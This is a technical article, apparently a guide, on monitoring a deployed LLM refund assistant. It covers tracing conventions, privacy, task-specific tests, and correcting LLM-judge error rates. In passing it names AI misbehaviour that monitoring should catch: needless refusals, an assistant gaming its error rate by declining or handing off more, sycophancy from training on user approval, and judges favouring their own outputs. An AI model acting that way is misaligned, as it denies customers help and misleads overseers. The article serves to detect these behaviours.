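The two model fields are more useful together than separately. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives an example in which the application requests "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". If the response model changes while the requested model stays the same, the provider has pointed the requested name to a different model. The fields won't reveal a serving fault, or a provider that reports the wrong model.

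A document's identifier may not be enough either. If the shop edits its returns page but keeps the same identifier, the trace no longer shows which text the assistant read. The shop could save each version of the page once and record the version number with each search.

The same approach works for the prompt. Future AGI, a vendor, suggests recording the prompt's identifier, version and a fingerprint of its template in custom fields alongside the standard ones. If the team stores each version of the template and policy pages, an engineer can rebuild most of an assembled prompt from the customer's messages and a few version numbers. But a rebuilt prompt shows what the software should have sent, and in the digest incident the software sent something else. The team should therefore also keep some prompts exactly as the model received them.

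The outcome is the field that takes the most work to record because it usually arrives after the conversation has ended. *Mind the Metrics* (Koc, Verre and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of the monitoring company Comet ML, lists the data that LLM monitoring tools typically collect, and the closest item to an outcome is user feedback. For a refund question, the shop needs to know whether the customer later received the decision its policy prescribes. The shop's order system holds that information, so the trace needs an order reference to link it to the order record.

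OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* provides a way to attach a late result. It defines a record that holds an evaluation's name, score, label and explanation, and links them to a model call or to the identifier of its response. Two weeks after a conversation, the shop could add "refund refused, policy allows it" to the answer that caused the problem. The shop has to do the evaluation itself, because the standard only defines how to record the result.

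### Adopting a standard that is still changing

By default, a trace that follows the conventions contains little more than infrastructure monitoring does. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, it includes model names, token counts and durations but no prompts or tool arguments. For the invented crisis, such a trace could show that some calls had failed with status 400, but not that their error messages had reached the final prompt. A team that installs the standard tools with their default settings could easily think it has the records it needs.

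The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, notes that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026. On 4 December, Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, reported that everything in it was still marked "Development", so names can change. The field for input tokens written to a cache has apparently been renamed already, since it contains "cache_creation" in the list from before the move and "cache_write" in Holloran's post. After an update, a chart that uses the old name would go blank or show zero, which is worse because readers could mistake it for a measurement. Holloran advises keeping the recording software at a fixed version.

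Providers can use the same name for different token counts. Suppose a request contains 100,000 input tokens, of which 95,000 come from the cache. OpenAI reports 100,000 input tokens, but Anthropic reports 5,000 because it leaves out cached tokens. Under the convention, the count should include all 100,000. If a developer copies Anthropic's figure into the standard field unchanged, the request would appear to be a twentieth of its real size and the calculated cache hit rate would be 1,900%.

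Retries can distort the record too. The convention treats a call and its automatic retries as one operation. Holloran warns that if a program records only the last attempt, a rejected request followed by a success looks like one fast call.

OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) acknowledges that fitting each new framework to the conventions takes substantial engineering time, and describes a trial in which AI agents do much of the work and engineers review it. A small team could start by recording the versions of the model, prompt, code and documents, which are easy to record and contain no customer text. These would have been enough to link several of the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic to a particular change, though not to explain them.

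### Keeping conversations without exposing customers

The trace fields that help most in finding the cause of a failure are also the most private. A refund conversation may contain a name, an address and an order number, and some customers will explain that they are returning something because of an illness or a death. Intruders could steal stored conversations, and staff could read them out of curiosity. But storing nothing also harms customers, because it makes wrong answers harder to investigate. Anthropic's engineers had this difficulty in 2025, when privacy rules limited their access to conversations.

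OpenTelemetry offers three options: record no content, which is the default; put it in the trace; or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the trace. It suggests putting content in the trace mainly where privacy rules don't apply or the storage complies with them, such as in testing before release, and storing it elsewhere for live systems with sensitive data. Separate storage allows separate permissions, so all the shop's engineers could see that a policy search took three seconds, while only a few people could open the conversation, and each access would be logged. Holloran points out that a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database.

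Redaction replaces personal details with placeholders before storage. A natural place to do this is in the function that OpenTelemetry's design lets an application supply, which receives the content first and can change it. Removing too much makes the record useless. If the function deletes every date, nobody can tell whether the headphones arrived 12 or 20 days ago. Replacing the delivery date with "20 days before this message" keeps the information the check needs. Redaction also misses some details. If it catches 98% of them and a typical conversation contains three, about 5,900 of every 100,000 stored conversations will still contain at least one.

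Sampling stores the content of only some conversations. At 5%, the shop holds a twentieth as much private text, which may be enough to estimate how often answers are wrong. But when a particular customer complains, there is only a 5% chance that her conversation is in the sample. The standard also recommends running the application's storage function on every request, whether or not the trace is in the sample, so a team that cuts its traces to 5% will still store the text of every conversation unless the function does its own sampling.

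Keeping all traces for a short time works better for complaints, provided the time is long enough for complaints to arrive. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a customer, 20 days after delivery, that she has 30 days to return sale headphones. She posts them on day 28, and the warehouse refuses them on day 33, 13 days after the conversation. The trace would still exist under a 30-day limit but not under a seven-day one. At 1,000 conversations a day, a 30-day limit means storing 30,000 at a time, compared with 365,000 after a year of keeping everything.

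A fault that continues for months keeps producing new examples, so the shop doesn't need the old ones to find the cause, though it may need a few to see when the fault began. Keeping a random 1% of redacted conversations for a year would add about 3,350. Conversations that customers complained about should go in a separate set, because mixing them into the random sample would make the assistant look worse than it is.

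A team can also run a check immediately and keep only the result. The shop's software could compare the assistant's promise with the order record and store "promised a refund against policy" without the conversation. This works only for problems that somebody has foreseen. It can also leak private text if the check is an LLM judge, because the standard evaluation record has a recommended field for a free-text explanation, which may quote the customer. That explanation would still be stored if the team turned off the recording of prompts and outputs.

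Aggregate summaries help analysts find problems nobody has foreseen. Anthropic's Clio system has a model summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that analysts see descriptions of groups instead of individual chats. At the shop, a similar system might reveal a growing group of customers disputing the return period for sale goods, but it couldn't show which policy page had misled the assistant in any one conversation. To avoid identifying people, Clio leaves out small groups, so a fault that affects only a few customers may never appear in its summaries.

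## General quality scores compared with tests written for the task

A complete trace shows what an application did, but somebody still has to decide which outputs count as good. A team can use a general score that works on any text, such as similarity to a reference answer or a rating for helpfulness, or it can write task-specific tests that check what the application's users need. General scores are easier to set up, but they can stay the same while the application gets much better at one task and much worse at another.

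*When "Better" Prompts Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested whether general improvements to a prompt help on every task. It used two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and three kinds of task: extracting data as JSON (a strict format that other software can read), answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions about format and refusals. The baseline prompts stated only what each task required. The "improved" prompts added common advice, such as leaving out preamble, citing sources in brackets and refusing disallowed requests.

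With Llama 3, extraction fell from 20 correct out of 20 to 18, document questions fell from 14 out of 15 to 12, and instruction-following rose from 8 out of 15 to 10. With Qwen 2.5, document questions fell by one and instruction-following rose by one, so the total stayed at 41 out of 50. These changes are too small to mean much, and two results that change at random move in the same direction half the time.

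A revised version of the paper has 30 cases per task and more prompts. "Generic rules" are general advice added to the user's prompt, and the "full system prompt" is the complete improved version. "Compatible guidance" also gives general advice but tells the model to keep each task's own rules on format and sources. The totals are calculated from the other rows.

| Cases passed | Baseline | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Compatible guidance |
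|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: extraction (30) | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen: document questions (30) | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen: instructions (30) | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| **Qwen: total (90)** | **50** | **48** | **65** | **69** |
| Llama: extraction (30) | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama: document questions (30) | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama: instructions (30) | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| **Llama: total (90)** | **39** | **44** | **68** | **69** |

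The generic rules changed Qwen's total by only two cases, which most teams would ignore. But extraction rose by 18 cases and document questions fell by 17, both changes of more than five standard errors. The full system prompt is more dangerous because it raised the total from 50 to 65, so a team that looked only at the total would release it. If 90% of an application's requests were document questions, as they might be for the online shop's assistant, and the other two tasks made up 5% each, the full system prompt would lower Qwen's success rate from 82% to 56%.

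Llama's extraction score also shows the effect of a scoring rule. With the baseline prompt, the model passed all 20 cases in the first version of the paper but none of the 30 in the revised version, which include the original 20. The likely reason is that the first scorer could extract JSON from surrounding text, while the revised one rejects any reply that isn't pure JSON. As a result, the improved prompt seemed to lower the extraction score in the first version, from January, but raise it in the revised version.

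Commey wrote the tasks, prompts and checks. The check on document questions looks only for citation marks and expected words, so some of the drops in score may reflect changes in citation format rather than accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that general advice can worsen performance on a particular task, but not of how often it does.

### Why the same answer can be right in one product and wrong in another

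The argument for task-specific monitoring starts with the application's purpose, which determines what counts as correct. Commey gives the example of a system that must answer from its documents, but whose only document about Shakespeare mentions *Hamlet*. Asked who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, it answers "William Shakespeare". That answer would be correct in a quiz, but it is a failure for this product because users can't check it against the source.

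A common score for such products is faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. In another of Commey's examples, an answer about aspirin makes four claims and the text supports three, so it scores 75% even though the fourth claim is true. The shop's assistant could score 100% and still give a customer the wrong deadline, if the search retrieves last year's returns page and the assistant repeats it accurately. Finding that error requires comparing the answer with the current policy.

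The shop penalizes a wrong answer four times as heavily when staff can take over as when they can't, but a general accuracy score counts both errors equally.

Both points are hard to dispute, but they would matter little in practice if general scores rose and fell with success on the task.

### How well general scores match expert judgement

BLEU and ROUGE are long-established automatic scores that measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) compared them with experts' ratings of answers to management problems. The researchers, who work for the company Sovrano AI, had 47 professionals write 413 problems from their own experience and grade the answers of six models. On 32 problems with an expert-written reference answer, the experts' ratings correlated at 0.27 with BLEU and 0.37 with ROUGE. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and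 GLM-5.2 received identical average scores on both measures, although the experts rated them 3.78, 3.57 and 3.30 out of 5.

Part of this mismatch comes from disagreement between the experts. When two of them rated the same answer on five general qualities, such as reasoning and communication, their ratings correlated at only 0.29. If their errors are independent, even a perfect score could correlate at no more than about 0.67 with the average of two such ratings (√(2 × 0.29/1.29)), so the correlation of 0.37 is less poor than it looks.

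The experts agreed more when they scored answers with a checklist written for the problem. Each checklist had five to ten things a good answer should do, and the correlation between two experts' scores was 0.52. This supports task-specific criteria more directly than the weak results for BLEU do, though people can also agree on a criterion that doesn't measure what matters.

Similarity scores have done poorly on other tasks too. *SEFORA* (2026) tested them on feedback on student essays, where BLEU had a correlation below 0.1 with annotators' judgements of how similar two comments were. Several scores based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, stayed below 0.3. The best reached 0.67, but only after the researchers put a phrase before each comment identifying it as an instructor's feedback on a student's paragraph, so even this general score worked best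 with information about the task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the strongest correlation between a similarity score and human ratings was 0.31 in the wrong direction, with more similar answers tending to get worse ratings.

General scores can differ from task-specific ones because a small change in wording can matter more than a large one. In a recipe, changing "200 g butter" to "800 g butter" takes one character and ruins the dish, while changing it to "0.2 kg butter" takes four and makes no difference. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) give this example in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, for which they wrote a separate scorer for each of 52 kinds of document. The recipe scorer separates the text into ingredients, steps and tips, then compares quantities and units. General measures, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, explained at most 25%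 of the variation in these specialised scores. The researchers compared the general measures with their own scorers and not with experts' judgements, so the result shows that the two kinds of score differ but not which is right.

LLM judges do better than word counts. When Arnal and colleagues gave DeepSeek v4-Pro the same grading forms as the experts, it ranked the six models in the same order but exaggerated the gaps between them. It rated the best model 4.54 where the experts gave 4.14, and the worst 2.72 where they gave 3.04. A team could trust it to choose between these models, but if they required an average score of 3, the judge would reject a model that the experts would pass.

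The judge's rankings also agreed with individual experts' rankings more than the experts' rankings agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues call this an artefact of the exaggerated gaps. However, their measure of agreement depends only on the order of the answers, so wider gaps could raise it only by breaking ties. A simpler explanation is that an individual expert's ratings are more erratic than the judge's. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) also found LLM judges fairly reliable. The judges' combined verdict matched the majority of three experts on about 78% of 200 examples from four communities.

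In these results, DeepSeek was applying checklists that experts had written for each problem. This suggests that a general model can do much of the scoring once somebody has defined success, but it doesn't show that general criteria are enough. None of the studies tested monitoring in live use, so they don't establish how many more faults a team would find with task-specific checks.

### The cost of a separate test for every application

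Task-specific tests have practical drawbacks. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists monitoring's dependence on the use case as a barrier. The paper draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants. One participant said that teams calculate metrics differently for different uses, which prevents the organisation from building simple monitoring tools for everyone.

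Separate metrics are also hard to compare. If a company's refund assistant passes 92% of its tests and its delivery assistant passes 85%, the second may be worse or may just have harder tests. A general score would put both on one scale, but Qwen's total of 50 out of 90 meant something different for each task. The cost of errors is a better common unit. The company could compare what each assistant's mistakes cost per 1,000 conversations, even though different things count as mistakes for each.

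In Naveed and colleagues' review, 13 sources report that generic monitors do poorly in particular domains, so teams have to rebuild them for each system. Only six offer any help with this.

Task-specific checks are also harder without ground truth, a reliable record of the right output. In live use, such records often arrive late, are expensive or don't exist. Scores such as BLEU have the same problem because they also need a reference answer. Arnal and colleagues had reference answers for only 33 of their 413 problems.

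Expert judgement takes a lot of time. In the same study, two experts graded each problem, and each took about five hours to grade six answers, for a total of more than 4,000 hours. From resampling, the researchers estimate that about 100 problems would have been enough to rank the models reliably, which would still take roughly 1,000 hours. Many checks take far less time, such as the shop's automatic comparison of promised refunds with order records. For the rest, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) suggests that LLM judges can indicate which outputs need an expert's attention, but warns that judges share the biases of the models they assess.

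Workshop participants also raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people treat it as a target. If managers reward the refund team for its pass rate, the team has a reason to write easy tests. General measures are also vulnerable, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT-4o partly on user approval. Another problem is the streetlight effect, in which people look where data are easy to get. A team could check return deadlines, which are easy to verify, and never check whether customers understood the reply. But this objection applies more strongly to relying on latency and word overlap, which are even easier to measure.

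Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how often each difficulty stops a team. Participants wanted standards and guidance on methods, which could still let each team define success. Rao and colleagues do not recommend replacing task-specific metrics with general ones.

### Where quality and infrastructure fit in NIST's categories

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The examples here apply them to the shop.

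| Category | NIST's question | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of refund decisions that match the policy |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Latency, traffic, error rate, saturation |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether customers understand the reply and can reach a person |
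| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to trick the assistant into paying a refund |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Whether replies respect consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers are wrongly refused more often |

All four golden signals of infrastructure monitoring belong to the operational category, so a team could track all of them and still monitor nothing in the other five categories. Output quality falls into two categories, because NIST's definition of human factors includes high-quality outputs, while functionality covers whether the system does its job. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A company that assigns each category to a different team should therefore decide explicitly who checks whether answers are correct.

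### Shared methods with a local definition of success

A middle position is to share monitoring formats and methods but define success separately for each application. OpenTelemetry's evaluation record already works this way. Statistical tests, sampling and the procedure for checking an LLM judge against people can also be the same across applications.

Laban and colleagues use the same procedure with all 52 of their scorers. A model makes an edit and then reverses it, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and merging them again. A parser then breaks the original and final documents into parts, and a function compares them. The parts and their weights are specific to the domain. In a recipe, ingredients and steps count for 40% each and tips for 20%.

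Even a single domain may be too broad for one definition of quality. For a cook with an allergic guest, losing the tip that a dish contains nuts matters far more than a 20% weight reflects. The weights would have to come from the people who use the recipes.

Commey proposes a template that takes a similar approach. For each type of failure, a team lists the material it needs to detect that failure and the evidence that its check works. For instance, if the search may miss the right page, the team records the correct page for each test question and measures how often the search finds it. The team chooses its own test cases and pass marks. Commey has not tested whether teams that use the template catch more faults. Naveed and colleagues still list reusable templates and the transfer of monitors between domains as open problems.

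On this evidence, the middle position is the most reasonable of the three. It addresses the complaint about shared tools without relying on scores that match expert judgement poorly. A team still has to decide what a good answer is and find out whether the customer got one. General scores can still serve as low-effort alarms that prompt the team to run its task-specific tests.

### Why criteria change as people read outputs

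A team can't finish defining success before it has seen any outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) explains why, based on a study of people using a tool to write criteria and grade a model's outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change their criteria, which the paper calls "criteria drift". Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had read.

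Suppose the shop's team starts with one criterion, that the reply gives the correct return deadline, and 45 of 50 replies pass. While reading them, someone notices that five of the passing replies don't mention the return label, and the warehouse refuses parcels without one. The team hadn't required this because nobody had imagined a reply that left it out. When they add the criterion, the score drops from 90% to 80%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

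Reading a model's outputs while writing the criteria can also bias them. Arnal and colleagues asked their problem writers to revise the problem, the checklist or both until a model's answers met no more than 60% of the checklist on average, which took about 30 attempts per problem. This process favours requirements that models tend to miss. The problem writers also wrote the expert answers, so they knew what the checklist contained. The experts' answers met the study's pass mark 92.4% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the best model, but these two design features probably account for some of that gap.

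Teams should therefore number each version of their criteria and apply any new criterion to old replies. If the shop's next version scores 84% under both criteria, it has improved on the rescored 80%, though it would look worse if compared with the original 90%. The team also needs a fresh sample to estimate how common the missing label is. It added the criterion because the fault happened to appear in these 50 replies, so the rate of five in 50 is probably too high.

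## A monitoring plan worked out for one application

Suppose the online shop's refund assistant now handles 10,000 conversations a day. Its owners want to know how often it fails and to notice quickly when it gets worse. Sisodia (2026), in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems*, surveyed recent monitoring research and found no framework for dividing a budget between kinds of monitoring. The sample sizes and thresholds in this plan are therefore assumptions that a real team would adjust.

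Four kinds of failure matter most:

- The assistant applies the wrong policy, such as giving a sale item the 30 days that apply to full-price goods.
- It invents a policy, such as a restocking fee that the shop has never charged.
- It refuses needlessly, by turning down a valid refund or by declining a question that the policy answers.
- It takes the wrong action with a tool, such as paying a refund twice or promising one that it never issues.

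### Checks in code and later outcomes

Ordinary code can check the decision in every conversation at almost no cost. Whenever the assistant decides a case, it fills in a short form recording whether it promised or refused a refund and what deadline it gave. The shop's software compares the form with the delivery date, the sale price and the current policy. An hour later, it checks the payment system for refunds that are missing, duplicated or for the wrong amount.

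These checks have gaps. The form may not match what the assistant told the customer. If the code and the assistant both use last month's policy, the check will pass a wrong answer. The code can't decide exceptions, such as faulty goods that qualify after the deadline, so it should send those to a reviewer. A broken check may also pass everything, as 67 of Wu's did for months. To catch this, the team can run ten known failures through the checks every day and confirm that all ten fail.

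Outcomes can reveal failures that nobody wrote a check for. The shop can count cases that customers reopen within 14 days, decisions that staff reverse and parcels that the warehouse refuses. But this evidence arrives late, and a customer may reopen a case only because the courier lost her parcel. These counts also miss customers who accept a wrong refusal. The code check finds those customers because it compares every refusal with the order record.

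The assistant could also avoid wrong answers just by declining more questions or handing more customers to staff. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) notes the second possibility for a customer-support agent. The shop should count handovers too, and have someone read a sample of them to see whether the customer needed a person. Scoring a correct transfer to a human separately from success or failure, as *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) does, makes this easier.

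Latency, error rates and cost belong on the same dashboard because they can help explain failures. If wrong answers and failed policy searches rise in the same hour, an engineer knows where to look first. A sudden fall in cost per conversation deserves as much attention as a rise, because the application may have switched to a weaker model.

### What an LLM judge adds

Code can't detect an invented restocking fee or a misleading sentence, so the shop also uses an LLM judge. For each conversation, the judge answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the assistant stated a rule that isn't in the policy, whether it declined a question that the policy answers, and whether it approved a return without mentioning the return label. The judge flags the conversation if any answer is yes.

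The judge needs evidence as well as the conversation. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* gives its judge the conversation, the business rules and the results of the agent's tool calls. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* gives its judge a rule-based record of tool use and tells it to consider only information that was available to the agent. That instruction is fair to the agent, but the shop's judge should also receive the current policy so that it can catch answers based on an out-of-date page.

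Cost is rarely a reason to judge only a sample. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 verdicts from five LLM judges released in 2026. At those prices, judging all 10,000 of a day's conversations would cost $3 to $73, if they are about as long as the study's prompts.

Accuracy is the greater problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared a judge with human reviewers on a deployed agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. In one batch, the judge found two of the nine problem patterns that the reviewers found. In another, it flagged nothing, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Its criteria covered the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalisation, but most of the defects concerned keeping track of the order, obeying safeguards and recovering from mistakes. The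 study covers only one system, but a judge's criteria can easily miss the main failures in any application, so the shop's questions start from its own list of failures.

Automated judges assess some qualities better than others. In *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), automated scores agreed with human ratings 76–92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy. The shop should therefore have human reviewers assess tone.

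### Known errors of LLM judges

Judges can favour an answer for its position, length or origin. The revised version of Commey's *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the effect of position at 5–15%, length at 10–20% and origin at 10–25%. Newer measurements vary much more from judge to judge.

When a judge compares two replies, as the shop's judge might before a release, their order can affect its verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed pairs of answers to 21 judges in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while the small model Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 points. Lukassen and colleagues found that, beyond chance, swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts for two judges from 2024, but at most six for the judges from 2026. The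 remedy is to ask in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdicts differ. Repeating the question in the same order won't expose the bias, because a judge can be both biased and highly consistent, as Qwen 3 8B was.

The effect of length varies between judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. All five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised the better answer when it was padded. An emotional tone still swayed them, which could matter for an assistant that apologises to upset customers. These tests all compared pairs of answers, so they only suggest what might go wrong with a judge that grades one conversation at a time. The shop can test its own judge on replies that reviewers approved, by checking whether it flags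 long ones more often than short ones.

A judge that grades single answers can also favor its own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program could verify, such as "no commas". Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass their own failed outputs than those of unrelated models. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. The shop should choose a judge from a different model family than its assistant.

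Raw agreement with human reviewers is a poor way to choose a judge when failures are rare. If 4% of conversations are bad, a judge that flags nothing agrees with reviewers 96% of the time. A judge that catches 85% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones agrees only 94.6% of the time, though it is far more useful. The shop should report the share of bad conversations missed and the share of good ones wrongly flagged as separate figures.

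### Correcting the share of flagged conversations

The judge flags 85% of bad answers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of good ones (its specificity). With these error rates, the share of flagged conversations differs greatly from the true failure rate.

| Per 10,000 conversations | Bad answers flagged | Good answers flagged | Share flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% are bad | 340 of 400 | 480 of 9,600 | 8.2% | 4% |
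| 8% are bad | 680 of 800 | 460 of 9,200 | 11.4% | 8% |
| 4% are bad, but the judge wrongly flags 7% of good answers | 340 of 400 | 672 of 9,600 | 10.1% | 6.4% |

When 4% of answers are bad, the judge flags twice that share, and most of its flags are wrong. If the share of bad answers then doubles, the flagged share rises by only 39%.

The correction comes from medical screening, where doctors estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. Let p be the true failure rate and q the share flagged. Flags come from bad answers that the judge catches and good answers that it flags by mistake:

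q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first row, p = (0.082 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.032/0.8, or 4%.

In the last row, the assistant hasn't changed but the judge has become stricter. The team still assumes a specificity of 95%, so it calculates (0.1012 − 0.05)/0.8 = 6.4% and might withdraw a healthy version. Each percentage point of error in the assumed false-flag rate moves the estimate by about 1.2 points.

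Mistakes in the other direction hide problems. Suppose the shop moves its assistant to the same model family as the judge, and the judge then misses 22.5% of bad answers instead of 15%. The true rate is still 4%, but the corrected estimate falls to 3.6%, which looks like an improvement. A new kind of failure that the judge can't tell from a good answer wouldn't move the estimate, however common it became.

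### Keeping the judge fixed and rechecking it

The correction works only while the judge's error rates stay the same, and a model update can change them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates of models that graded essays, and in four of them agreement with human scores measurably shifted. The team should therefore keep the judge's exact model version, prompt, criteria and settings unchanged, and record them with every verdict.

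Newer judges aren't reliably stricter or better either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one. The average score would have shown only that Mistral had become more lenient.

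A fixed set of labelled conversations can show whether the judge has changed. Before monitoring starts, the shop picks 1,000 conversations at random, and two people label each one. At a failure rate of 4%, about 960 are good and 40 bad. The current judge then scores the same conversations every day, for at most about $7. Changes to the assistant can't affect these old conversations, so a lasting shift in the verdicts must come from the judge. If the judge newly flags 29 good answers and clears 10 that it used to flag, the shift is unlikely to be due to chance.

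*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this method in simulated streams of conversations, where a newer version of Gemini replaced the judge partway through. With 200 labelled items and one rescored for every five new conversations, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 streams on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items and one rescored for every 20 conversations, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset. A small set that the judge rarely rescores therefore gives little protection against an unnoticed change of judge.

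But *PromptOps* (2026) describes how an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people because users, policies or cases have changed. If the shop starts selling furniture with a separate collection service, the judge may flag correct answers about that service. The old labelled conversations don't include such answers, so the team also needs to label recent ones.

A new version of the assistant also calls for fresh labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the correction remains valid when the failure rate changes, provided the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler (2026) gives an example where this condition fails in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw verdicts from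 the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers.

When the provider retires the judge's version, the team should run the old and new versions side by side on the labelled set before switching. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls. They recommend recalibrating if scores shift uniformly, rescoring old items if the ranking changes, and rejecting the new judge if it gives nearly everything the same score. For the shop's pass/fail judge, this means estimating both error rates again and rescoring recent conversations, so that the chart doesn't jump on the day of the switch.

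### Human review and the remaining uncertainty

Each week, reviewers read 500 of the 70,000 conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team draws 250 at random from those the judge flagged and 250 from the rest. Suppose reviewers find that 104 of the flagged conversations are bad (41.6%) and so are 2 of the others (0.8%). If the judge flagged 8.2% of the week's conversations, the estimated failure rate is

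0.082 × 41.6% + 0.918 × 0.8% = 4.1%

This estimate doesn't depend on the judge's error rates, so it stays valid if the judge changes. Its margin of error is about 1.1 points at 95% confidence, compared with 1.7 points for 500 conversations drawn without regard to the verdicts. This margin is approximate because it depends heavily on the two failures the judge missed. Combining four weeks of samples would make the margin more reliable and reduce it to about 0.6 points.

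The weekly estimate is slow, so the team also calculates a daily one from the judge's verdicts and the correction formula. Its uncertainty has three parts, which Lee and colleagues combine as follows:

variance of p = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here n is the number of conversations the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the labelled set. With n = 10,000, m₀ = 960 and m₁ = 40, the margin is 1.9 points, so the daily estimate of 4% has a range of roughly 2% to 6%. A team that treated the judge's error rates as exactly known would report a margin of 0.7 points. Judging more conversations would barely narrow the margin, because almost four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often the judge flags good answers.

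If the daily estimate stays at 6.4% for a week while reviewers find about 4%, the judge's error rates have probably changed. A report should therefore give both estimates with their ranges, the number of human labels and the judge's version. According to Rao and colleagues, participants in the NIST workshops complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results.

Neither margin accounts for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly fail 1% of good answers, the estimate rises by almost one percentage point. A second person should check every failure and some of the passes.

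*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar routine that Netflix uses for the short messages explaining why it recommends a title. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 messages, drawn from those the LLM judge passed, sent back for revision or dropped. An alert goes off if the judge's agreement with the majority falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. This threshold allows for weeks with hard cases, but it also falls when raters are careless, and a standard deviation from as few as three raters is imprecise. The judge never triggered the alert in a five-week trial. Reviewers still found problems that the agreement scores missed, such as messages that met every criterion but were confusing.

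At two minutes per conversation, the shop's weekly review takes about 17 hours, plus the second checks. If a wrong answer costs $45, as estimated earlier, lowering the failure rate by one percentage point saves about $4,500 a day, so the review is worth its cost if it leads to even a small improvement.

### Sampling by slice

Suppose 10% of conversations are about sale goods, and the failure rate in those conversations rises from 4% to 20%. The share of all conversations that are flagged rises only from 8.2% to 9.5%, but the share for sale goods rises to 21%. In Li's simulations, separate monitors for each topic detected a mild fault confined to one topic, but a monitor that combined all topics never did.

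If the team chose its 500 weekly reviews without regard to the type of purchase, only about 50 would be sale conversations. It could raise that number to 150, but would then need to weight the results by each group's share of traffic. With failure rates of 20% for sale goods and 3% for the rest, the unweighted average would be 8.1%, while the true rate is 4.7%.

It is also useful to split the results by difficulty. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), agents handled complaints with a clear remedy, such as replacing a product, better than those that needed sustained inquiry. If the assistant fails on 20% of the shop's complex cases and 2.2% of its simple ones, the overall failure rate rises from 4% to 5.8% when complex cases go from 10% to 20% of traffic, even though the assistant is no worse at either kind.

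### Releasing a change

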